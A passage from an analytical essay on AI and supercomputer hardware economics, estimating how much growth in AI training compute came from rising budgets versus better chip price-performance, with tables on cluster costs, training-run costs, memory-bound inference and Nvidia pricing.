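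Even 30% is high compared with grid simulations, because training processes many tokens together. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token in a forward pass. If the chip fetches the parameter once for a batch of 4,000 tokens, it can perform about 4,000 operations per byte, not counting the other data it has to move. Nvidia's H100, with about 990 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, needs only about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. HPCG performs one-sixth of an operation per byte. Training loses performance mostly because chips wait for one another, exchange results and perform steps that are not matrix multiplications.

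MFU depends on which peak is used as the denominator. Meta reported 390 teraFLOP/s per chip in 2025 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 GPUs. If these were H100s, that is 39% of the 16-bit peak but only 20% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. A year earlier, Meta's largest Llama 3 model ran at 380–430 teraFLOP/s per H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The clusters and models differed, so this is not a clean test of 8-bit training. Still, a series based on advertised peaks would show speed per chip doubling between the two runs, even though the chips did almost the same amount of work per second.

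### Running a model instead of training it

When a model answers a question (inference), it generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on the previous one. The chip then has little chance to reuse what it fetches. *Memory-Bound Inference* works through the case of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters on an H100. The parameters occupy 14 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce each token. At 3.35 terabytes per second this takes 4.2 milliseconds, so the limit is about 238 tokens a second. Producing a token takes about 14 billion operations, or one per byte, so the chip runs at 3.3 teraFLOP/s. That is about 0.3% of its peak, even lower than the fraction most supercomputers reach on HPCG. (The calculation gives the H100's 16-bit peak as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, which is Nvidia's figure for matrices with half their entries set to zero. The ordinary peak is half that.)

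A company can raise this fraction by serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user, but each user waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 per user, and one request in ten waited over nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161 and the corresponding delay was 0.2 seconds. Total output was 61 times higher with 1,536 requests than with five, although peak speed was the same.

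AI agents depend even more on memory because they carry out long tasks and repeatedly reread a growing record of their work. Epoch AI models their requests as 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, compared with 8,000 for general use. The system stores intermediate results for all that text to avoid processing it again. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, these results strain the capacity of fast memory, and the system often has to move them between chips or to slower storage.

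Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposes an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales and finds that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while total computing capacity in 8-bit FLOP/s grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per FLOP/s therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8 (4.6 ÷ 2.6). On a logarithmic scale, growth in FLOP/s explains 63% of the growth in inference capacity, and the rest comes from chips and systems better suited to the task.

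Peak speed has tended to overstate growth for grid simulations, but it recently understated growth for AI inference. One year is too short to establish a trend, especially since a new generation of chips can quickly change the mix of sales. The 4.6-fold increase also partly reflects customers buying more chips, so it does not measure growth in price-performance.

### The price of useful work

The prices of the flagship supercomputers allow a rough comparison of the cost of peak speed with the cost of HPCG speed. Summit scored 2.93 petaFLOP/s on HPCG.

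| Machine | Year | Price in 2018 dollars | Dollars per peak teraFLOP/s | Dollars per HPCG gigaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2018 | $207m | 1,000 | 71 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | $980m | 1,800 | 61 |
| Frontier | 2022 | $515m | 250 | 37 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | $480m | 170 | 28 |

Between Summit and El Capitan, peak speed per dollar rose about sixfold (a factor of 1.34 a year), but HPCG speed per dollar rose only 2.6-fold (1.17 a year). Spending accounts for 47% of the growth over those six years when measured by HPCG, compared with 32% when measured by peak speed, so for programs limited by memory, higher budgets mattered almost as much as better technology. Programs that mostly do dense matrix arithmetic got much more of the sixfold gain. The typical El Capitan user's gain probably falls between the two, but no published series of prices and application speeds shows where.

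Most of Fugaku's apparent extravagance disappears when speed is measured with the HPCG benchmark. Fugaku cost about 3.3 times as much per unit of peak speed as an American flagship of the same year, but only about 1.2 times as much per unit of HPCG speed. Japan spent much of the extra money on a machine that could supply data to its processors fast enough to keep them busy.

The same choice between arithmetic and memory affects what AI companies get for their money. Peak FLOP/s per dollar is a reasonable guide to the cost of training, provided the precision stays the same, because published utilisation figures mostly differ by less than a factor of two. But it can miss large changes in the cost of running models. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more and faster memory, and Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports up to 1.9 times the throughput on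 a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If the two chips cost the same, FLOP/s per dollar would show no improvement, even though the cost of generating text could fall by almost half.

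## How much of the growth in AI training compute came from spending

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth by a factor of about 11.5 a year. The total increase was 300,000-fold, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays Go. That result depended heavily on using AlphaGo Zero as the endpoint. Epoch AI notes that AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to simulate games for training data, and analysts disagree about whether to count that compute. Epoch AI's current database lists only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, probably excluding the simulated games. That is about 1,400 times AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or growth by a factor of 4.2 a year.

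### Growth rates since 2010

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. The estimate covers 428 notable models, meaning ones that set a benchmark record, drew many citations, were historically important or were widely used. A regression on the same page gives a factor of 4.7 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For the largest language models alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

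The growth rate of training compute can vary a lot depending on which models are included. Epoch AI analysed data up to May 2024 and found that the training compute of notable language models had grown by a factor of 9.5 a year since 2017. But these models started out much smaller than other AI models and were catching up until around mid-2020. After that, the training compute of the ten largest language models grew by a factor of about 5 a year.

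Training compute for the largest models of every kind grew more slowly after 2018, by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up on modest GPU clusters until they reached about 10²² FLOP, above which they needed large dedicated clusters. If this is right, some of the growth before 2018 needed little new money, but Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation.

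The same analysis tested the rates by extending them from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. At 4 to 5 times a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. The same rates would give between 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

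### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

To find out where this growth came from, Epoch AI looked at models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest when they came out. It fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the peak speed of each chip, then repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples to see how much the growth rates varied.

| Factor | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Growth share |
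|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | |

The three rates multiply to only 3.65 because each comes from a different sample of models, as developers don't disclose the same figures for every model. For models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which agrees well with the direct measurement.

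The ranking of the sources of growth is fairly stable. If the sample includes only the five largest models at each date, the share due to more chips rises to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year, probably because the longer period captures more of the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation seems to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth in compute, but that estimate comes from only 22 models. In a separate sample of 38 large language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, a little slower than in the table.

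More chips and longer runs together account for about 74% of the growth. If an hour on one chip had always cost the same, spending would also account for 74%, because developers would pay in proportion to chips and hours. For a developer that owns its chips and doesn't count the extra hours as a cost, spending would account for only the 41% that came from more chips. Both percentages are probably too low, because newer chips also cost more than older ones. The cost of whole clusters gives some idea of how much more.

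### What AI clusters cost

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a cluster had to be on a single campus, contain chips suitable for AI and be at least 1% as fast as the leading system at the time. The researchers fitted trends to the 57 clusters that ranked in the top ten when they began operating.

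The peak 16-bit speed of these leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.54 a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing by a factor of 1.60. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.92 a year after inflation, which gives

spending's growth share = log 1.92 ÷ log 2.54 = 0.65 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 70%

Spending accounted for 70% of the growth and extra chips for only half, because the cost per chip also rose. Each chip, including its share of the servers and network, cost about 20% more every year (1.92 ÷ 1.60 = 1.20), or three times as much after six years. In supercomputers before 2008, by contrast, the cost per socket probably fell by about 18% a year, so buyers could add processors much faster than they raised their budgets.

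The largest cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip with servers and network. This leaves out the building and the power supply. For clusters without a published price, they use the formula

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

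The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of each server, 1.23 covers the network between servers, and 0.85 represents a 15% discount for large buyers.

Spending's share varies somewhat with the number format and with who owns the clusters:

| Leading clusters | Number format | Yearly growth in speed | Yearly growth in cost | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 16-bit | 2.54× | 1.92× | 70% |
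| All owners | 8-bit, since mid-2021 | 2.60× | 1.99× | 72% |
| All owners | Fastest available | 2.55× | 1.76× | 60% |
| Companies | 16-bit | 2.69× | 2.06× | 73% |
| Companies | 8-bit, since mid-2021 | 3.17× | 2.39× | 76% |
| Companies | Fastest available | 3.00× | 2.05× | 65% |
| Governments and universities | 8-bit, since mid-2021 | 1.79× | 1.34× | 50% |

Spending has a smaller share in the rows for the fastest available format because the speed gained from shorter numbers is counted there as hardware improvement. That is reasonable if developers use those formats for training, but many early chips supported 8-bit arithmetic years before developers trained large models with it. The 16-bit rows avoid this problem but exclude the real gain from 8-bit training in recent years.

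Public buyers also seem to get better prices than companies. El Capitan has 22% of the 16-bit speed of Colossus and cost about 9% as much, so Colossus cost roughly 2.6 times as much per unit of speed. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that Oak Ridge got a discount of nearly half on Summit's GPUs. Governments owned most of the leading clusters in 2019 and companies owned most of them by 2025, which could have exaggerated the growth in costs. But this shift does not explain the result, because spending's share is slightly higher when the sample includes only companies.

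### What training runs cost

A training run costs much less than the cluster it runs on, because a company can use the same chips for other work before and afterwards. Epoch AI therefore charges each run only for the part of the hardware's life that it uses. If a company spreads the cost of a $7 billion cluster evenly over four years, a run that occupies the whole cluster for three months costs about $440 million.

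In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at a factor of 3.5 a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, this gives

spending's growth share = log 3.5 ÷ log 5 = 1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 78%

Epoch AI gives no confidence interval for the 3.5, and another of its pages gives a much lower growth rate for spending on large-scale training, a factor of 2.4 a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rate since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If spending had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year while training compute grew by a factor of 5, spending would account for 54% of the growth in compute.

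Cost growth of 3.5 times a year fits the recent data better than 2.4. If compute grew 5 times a year, cost growth of 2.4 would mean that a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computation each year, but most estimates of chip price-performance growth are between 1.3 and 1.5. Cost growth of 3.5 implies 1.43. The 2.4 estimate also covers an earlier period, which includes much of the move to 16-bit arithmetic and, after 2018, somewhat slower growth in compute. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest models grew 4.2 times a year after 2018. At that rate, cost growth of 2.4 means spending accounted for 61% of the growth in compute.

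Individual models point to a rate between the two. Epoch AI's cost estimates, in 2023 dollars, include three models that were each the largest known when they came out:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2m | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40m | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500m | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

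From GPT-3 to Grok 4, cost rose 250-fold and compute about 1,600-fold, so spending supplied 75% of the growth on a log scale. Its share was 71% up to GPT-4 and 80% after that. Cost grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The cluster data suggest the same rate for companies, with hardware cost growing by a factor of 2.05 a year and longer runs contributing a further factor of 1.4.

Longer training runs account for a good part of the 78% of growth that didn't come from price-performance. If training compute grows fivefold a year and run length grows by a factor of 1.4, longer runs supply about 21% of the growth (log 1.4 ÷ log 5). Spending on more and costlier chips then supplies about 57%, and price-performance 22%. Developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely, so this part of the growth will eventually stop.

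Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap between their growth factor of 1.9 for hardware costs and the 2.4 for training run costs partly to longer runs and partly to rising staff costs. Longer runs alone are enough to explain it, since multiplying the hardware factor of 1.92 by the 1.4 for run length gives 2.7. According to Epoch AI, the 2.4 covers only GPUs, other hardware and energy, so it excludes staff. Cottier and colleagues nevertheless estimate that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, while energy was only 2–6% of the total.

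### Why the shares differ from those of supercomputers

Spending supplied about 11% of the growth in flagship supercomputers since the Cray-1, but 70% or more in AI:

| Machines | Period | Yearly growth in speed or compute | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in price-performance | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship supercomputers | 1977–2022 | 1.66× | 1.06× | 1.57× | 11% |
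| Summit to El Capitan | 2018–2024 | 1.55× | 1.15× | 1.34× | 32% |
| Leading AI clusters | 2019–2025 | 2.54× | 1.92× | 1.36× | 70% |
| Largest AI training runs | Since 2020 | 5× | 3.5× | 1.43× | 78% |

Nearly all of the difference in growth between AI clusters and flagship supercomputers comes from budgets. Performance per dollar rose by about 36–43% a year for AI hardware, similar to the rate for supercomputers in the same years and slower than the rate for supercomputers over the whole period since 1977. If budgets for AI clusters had grown by 6% a year, as they did for flagships, the leading clusters would have become about 1.44 times faster each year (1.06 × 1.36), close to the 1.38 times a year by which the top machine on the TOP500 has grown since 2013.

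Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why AI clusters outpaced the TOP500: companies raised their investment quickly while government budgets rose slowly, and AI chips improved faster than ordinary processors. The table supports the first reason. On the second, AI chips may have improved faster per chip, but much of that improvement came with a higher price. Pilz and colleagues may also exaggerate the contrast with the long-run record. They report that the performance of the top TOP500 machine grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, but the published scores give a factor of about 1.7 a year from 1993 to 2026.

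Spending accounts for a large share of AI's compute growth partly because AI budgets started small, while governments were already spending heavily. Summit, which led the AI clusters in 2019, cost around $200 million, whereas GPT-3's training run a year later cost an estimated $2 million. A company could multiply a budget of that size by 250 and still spend less than the price of El Capitan.

### How far errors could change the result

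Errors in cost matter much more for AI than for supercomputers, because the total growth is smaller. Doubling the price of El Capitan would add only three percentage points to spending's share of an 18-billion-fold increase. Doubling the cost of Grok 4 would raise spending's share of the growth since GPT-3 from 75% to 84%, and halving it would lower the share to 65%.

Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true value. If they overstate every cluster's cost by the same factor, the growth rate does not change. For spending's true share to be 50% rather than 70%, they would have to overstate the cost of the newest clusters by about three times as much as that of the oldest. Such a large error is possible because they assume the same 15% discount for every buyer in every year. Manufacturers rarely publish wholesale prices, and Google does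 not sell the chips it designs for its own models, so the researchers infer their value from comparable Nvidia chips.

A wrong price for Frontier can distort its comparison with Colossus. *AI Supercomputers*, the web page by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues for the same dataset, gives Frontier a "reported cost of $200M", while the 2025 paper gives $600 million, in line with other estimates. The page may have confused Frontier with Summit, which cost about $200 million. Colossus has about 14 times the 16-bit speed of Frontier. If Frontier cost $600 million, the cost rose about 12-fold between the two machines, and spending explains 94% of the growth. If Frontier cost $200 million, the cost rose 35-fold, which would mean a dollar bought far less computing in 2025 than in 2022.

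Even the 94% is well above the 70% from the fitted trend, because Frontier's buyer got a better price than xAI. The speed of the leading cluster also grew more slowly than the fitted rate. Colossus was about 57 times as fast as Summit, so speed grew by a factor of only about 1.9 a year between January 2019 and March 2025. Summit was far ahead of most other clusters in 2019, and the rest of the top ten caught up. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that several large systems from 2017 and 2018 lie well above their trend, and including them would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers.

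The dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in clusters. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, under 4% of Google's own and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do. These gaps affect totals more than growth rates, provided the dataset is equally likely to include the largest clusters in every year. But the researchers could match only about half of the 25 largest training runs to a cluster.

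Developers have become less open about their models. To find undisclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models with benchmark scores at least as high as those of models known to have used that much compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes its "confident" estimates of training compute as accurate within a factor of three, its "likely" estimates within a factor of ten and its "speculative" estimates within a factor of thirty. Over five years, a threefold error in the estimate for the last model would change a growth rate of 5x a year to 4x or 6.2x, and a tenfold error would change it to 3.2x or 7.9x. Fitting a line through many models reduces this effect, unless the estimates have become increasingly too high or too low as disclosure declined.

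Some cost estimates are plainly wrong. Epoch AI lists FLAN 137B, a 2021 Google model, with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and a cost of $200,000. That would be ten times as much computation per dollar as for Grok 4 four years later. The cost probably covers only the final stage of training, while the FLOP figure covers all of it.

The estimates of cost and compute are also not independent. When analysts know how many chips a developer used and for how long, they calculate the compute from the chips' speed and the cost from their price. The training run's estimated price-performance then depends on the assumed chip price, so a wrong price distorts the share of growth attributed to spending even if the number of chips is right.

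### The largest data centre and training run

Colossus has since lost its lead to Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis and belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, 7.5 times as much as Colossus had 20 months earlier. This is ahead of the old trend, since Pilz and colleagues had projected the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for June 2026 and one million for June 2027.

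Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, reports an Epoch AI estimate of $48.7 billion in capital costs for the whole Memphis campus, with 670,000 accelerators. The original Colossus had $7 billion of hardware, and adding the cost of a building, at the $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues assume, brings its capital costs to about $10 billion. On these figures, capital costs would have risen about fivefold, and spending would again account for nearly 80% of the growth. This is only a rough check, because the $48.7 billion and the 1.5 million H100s may not cover exactly the same buildings.

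Several models share this capacity. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once in April 2026, including two with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. SpaceX has also agreed to supply computing power to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, under contracts involving about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that much computation in about ten days if all of it worked on a single run at 40% utilisation. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Developers have probably completed larger runs without disclosing enough for an estimate, but growth may also have slowed.

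Companies have good reasons not to use all their chips for one training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips to answer users' questions and run experiments.

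## How fast AI chips improve per dollar

A company with a constant AI budget can still buy a faster cluster every year, because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same money. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

The estimate combines sales, prices and specifications for 24 chips. Epoch AI gives each chip a score, its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is the same either way. For each quarter,

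price-performance = sum of (score × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The chips that buyers spend most on therefore count most. Each chip has one representative price for the whole period, except the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The prices cover only the accelerator, not the server or network.

### One change of generation

Adding up the quarterly figures by year shows how uneven the growth was:

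| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Spending's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39bn | 0.88 | | | |
| 2024 | $120bn | 1.09 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 85% |
| 2025 | $196bn | 2.08 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 43% |

From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year, because most of the money was spent on the H100 and the closely related H200. Nvidia then began selling its Blackwell generation. The GB200 offers about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the later GB300 about 2.3 times. By the last quarter of 2025, these two products accounted for 79% of spending, and average price-performance had more than doubled since mid-2024.

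Spending's share of the growth in total computing power sold fell by half between 2024 and 2025, mostly because a new product arrived. A share calculated over one or two years therefore depends heavily on where those years fall in Nvidia's product cycle.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for annual growth, a factor of 1.36 to 1.66, probably understates the uncertainty because it comes from resampling 12 quarters that contain only one big change of chip generation. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives a factor of 1.40 a year instead of 1.49. Growth had nearly stopped by the end of the series, at about 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, because most buyers had already switched to Blackwell.

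The next jump in performance per dollar should come from Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor. It brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The size of the jump is hard to judge from Nvidia's own claims. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous systems and cuts the cost of a token 35-fold. But Kress also put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $40 billion, up from $25 billion for Blackwell. If customers pay 1.6 times as much per gigawatt for 30 times the output, their hardware cost per token falls about 19-fold. The throughput and token-cost claims may describe different workloads, and both concern running models, not training them.

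### Longer records

Most earlier estimates of price-performance growth are lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites a 2019 estimate by AI Impacts, a research group, that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors had historically doubled every 2.3 years, or grown by a factor of 1.35 a year. It also cites an estimate of a doubling every 4.4 years, or a factor of 1.17 a year. In a later note on the paper's Alignment Forum version, the researchers called their work accurate in a narrow sense but possibly misleading, because they had measured only 32-bit arithmetic while AI developers were moving to numbers with fewer bits.

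According to Epoch AI, the speed of individual chips has grown by a factor of 1.36 a year in 16-bit arithmetic, and by a similar factor in 32-bit. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a lower figure of about 1.20 for raw operations per second and counts gains from matrix units and shorter number formats separately. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers 47 accelerators, finds that memory bandwidth grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.19 a year, doubling about every four years.

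If chips are getting more expensive, performance per dollar should grow more slowly than performance per chip. But the recent rate for performance per dollar, 1.49 a year, is higher than the 1.36 for speed, partly because the 1.36 covers many minor chips that few AI companies bought, and partly because the 1.49 describes three years that ended just after a big improvement. Assuming that 1.49 will hold for another decade would be risky. The cluster data from 2019 to early 2025, which include servers and networks, also gave 1.36 a year, and a long-run rate of around 1.4 fits more of the evidence.

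### Transistors, matrix units and shorter numbers

Nvidia's main data-centre chips show where the speed came from. The B300 is the GPU in a GB300, and all speeds are peaks in teraFLOP/s from Epoch AI's hardware data:

| Chip | Year | Ordinary 32-bit | Matrix units, 19-bit | Matrix units, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 9.3 | None | None |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | None | 120 |
| A100 | 2020 | 20 | 160 | 310 |
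| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 490 | 990 |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| B300 | 2025 | 80 | 1,200 | 2,500 |

Ordinary 32-bit speed per chip rose 8.6-fold in nine years, or about 1.26-fold a year, mainly because transistors became smaller and more numerous. The real price of a chip rose about 5.5-fold over the same period, from the P100 to the GB300, so speed per dollar improved only 1.6-fold, or about 5% a year. This is roughly what one would expect if the cost of a transistor has barely fallen since 2012.

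Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, gave a much larger gain. An ordinary arithmetic unit fetches two numbers, multiplies them and adds the result to a running total. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers in one step. It uses each number in several multiplications, as LINPACK does with its larger blocks, so less of the chip's area and power goes to moving data and issuing instructions. On the V100, the first of these chips to have them, matrix units were about four times as fast as ordinary units working on numbers of the same length.

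Shorter numbers save circuitry because chips multiply much as people do on paper. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. Halving the length of a number can therefore cut the size of a multiplier by more than half, and also halves the data the chip has to move. In practice, it usually doubles peak speed. AI models tolerate the loss of accuracy because their answers depend on sums over huge numbers of parameters, where small rounding errors tend to cancel.

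The longest step in the series is from 32-bit arithmetic on the P100 to 4-bit arithmetic on the B300. Epoch AI puts the GB300's score at about 200 times the P100's, which corresponds to roughly 15,000 teraFLOP/s in 4-bit numbers. A comparison of headline speeds would therefore show a gain of about 1,600-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 8.6× | 29% |
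| Matrix units, with 19-bit numbers | 15× | 37% |
| Shortening numbers from 19 bits to 4 | 12.5× | 34% |

At least a third of the growth came from using number formats with fewer bits. The true share is higher, because the 19-bit format in the middle row is itself a shortened 32-bit format.

Epoch AI's score is meant to remove this effect, since halving the length of the numbers cancels out a doubling of speed. But the GB300 is about six times as fast in 4-bit numbers as in 16-bit ones, and the score cancels out only a fourfold gain. For a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers, the GB300 offers about 1.5 times the performance per dollar of an H100, rather than 2.3 times. It is also slightly worse value than the GB200, which has the same 16-bit speed and costs less. Refitting Epoch AI's trend with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers overall growth from 1.49 to about 1.40 times a year.

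But a developer who switched to shorter numbers gained more than Epoch AI's rate implies. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training between early 2023 and late 2025 would have doubled the operations per dollar on top of the measured trend, raising the growth rate to about 1.9x a year. This assumes the developer could use the extra speed. Meta apparently could not when it trained Llama 4 Behemoth partly in 8-bit arithmetic.

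Growth from shorter numbers will run out because few bits remain to remove. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Halving the length twice more would leave one bit. Even if training worked at that length and each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, or about three and a half years of growth at a factor of 1.49 a year. Matrix units are also a one-time gain, like the earlier switch to commodity clusters, although designers have kept enlarging the units. Once a chip devotes most of its arithmetic circuitry to short-number matrix multiplication, further growth depends on better manufacturing, larger chips and lower prices.

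### Prices depend on demand

Buyers pay much more for a chip than it costs to make. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, so its products cost about 25 cents to make per dollar of revenue. Operating expenses, which include research, were another 8 cents.

Nvidia's profit margin affects comparisons between manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's production costs were about 27% of its revenue in late 2025. If the GB300 were priced at that share of its sale price, it would offer about 50% more performance per dollar than the TPU. This comparison is rough because Nvidia's margin covers all its products, but it suggests that Google's advantage comes mostly from not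 paying Nvidia's profit. If more AI companies design their own chips, average price-performance will rise even if the technology doesn't improve.

Weaker demand could have the same effect. Nvidia's gaming products had a gross margin of about 58% in mid-2026, according to S&P Global (2026). If competition pushed the whole company's margin down to that level and production costs stayed the same, prices would fall by 39% and each dollar would buy 1.65 times as much, equal to about 15 months of improvement at the recent rate. Nvidia could cut prices by two-thirds at its current sales volume before making an operating loss. That would triple price-performance but, like the smaller cut, would be a one-time gain.

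Memory prices, by contrast, are rising. Kress told investors in August 2026 that Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory", that the increases had exceeded its expectations, and that prices would rise further in 2027. She attributed the shortage largely to the construction of AI data centres. Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that they reached $390 billion by November.

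Nvidia's forecasts give some idea of the effect on chip prices. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. Production costs would rise 13%, from 25 cents to about 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue, though the launch of its Vera Rubin chips may account for part of the increase. Nvidia has already arranged price increases that take effect the following quarter. To restore its earlier margin, it would have to charge 13% more, which would cancel about four months of growth in price-performance.

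Rising budgets have therefore made each dollar buy somewhat less than it otherwise would have. If budgets level off, suppliers can catch up with demand, and buyers should recover part of that loss. That may take a while, since Nvidia expects shortages to last until at least early 2028.

Over a longer period, lower revenue could slow the technology's progress. One reader of The Next Platform's 2025 article argued that without AI there might not be enough money to advance chip factories even at their current pace, which was already slower than in the past. The risk is probably greater for chip and memory manufacturers than for Nvidia, which at its present margin could cover its operating expenses with about a ninth of its current revenue. The manufacturers have to build expensive plants years before they sell anything from them, so they depend much more on expected growth. A plateau in spending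 would be much less dangerous than a collapse, because if AI companies kept spending at the 2026 level, their suppliers would still have far more to invest than they had in 2023.

### Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic

Many simulations need 64-bit numbers because small errors accumulate over millions of steps. The people who run these simulations have gained little from the changes that made AI chips faster, and they pay the higher prices that AI demand has caused. 64-bit speed per dollar improved by a factor of 1.34 a year from Summit to El Capitan, partly because Oak Ridge and Livermore switched from Nvidia to AMD processors. The Next Platform expects that after El Capitan, $200 million will buy much less speed in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

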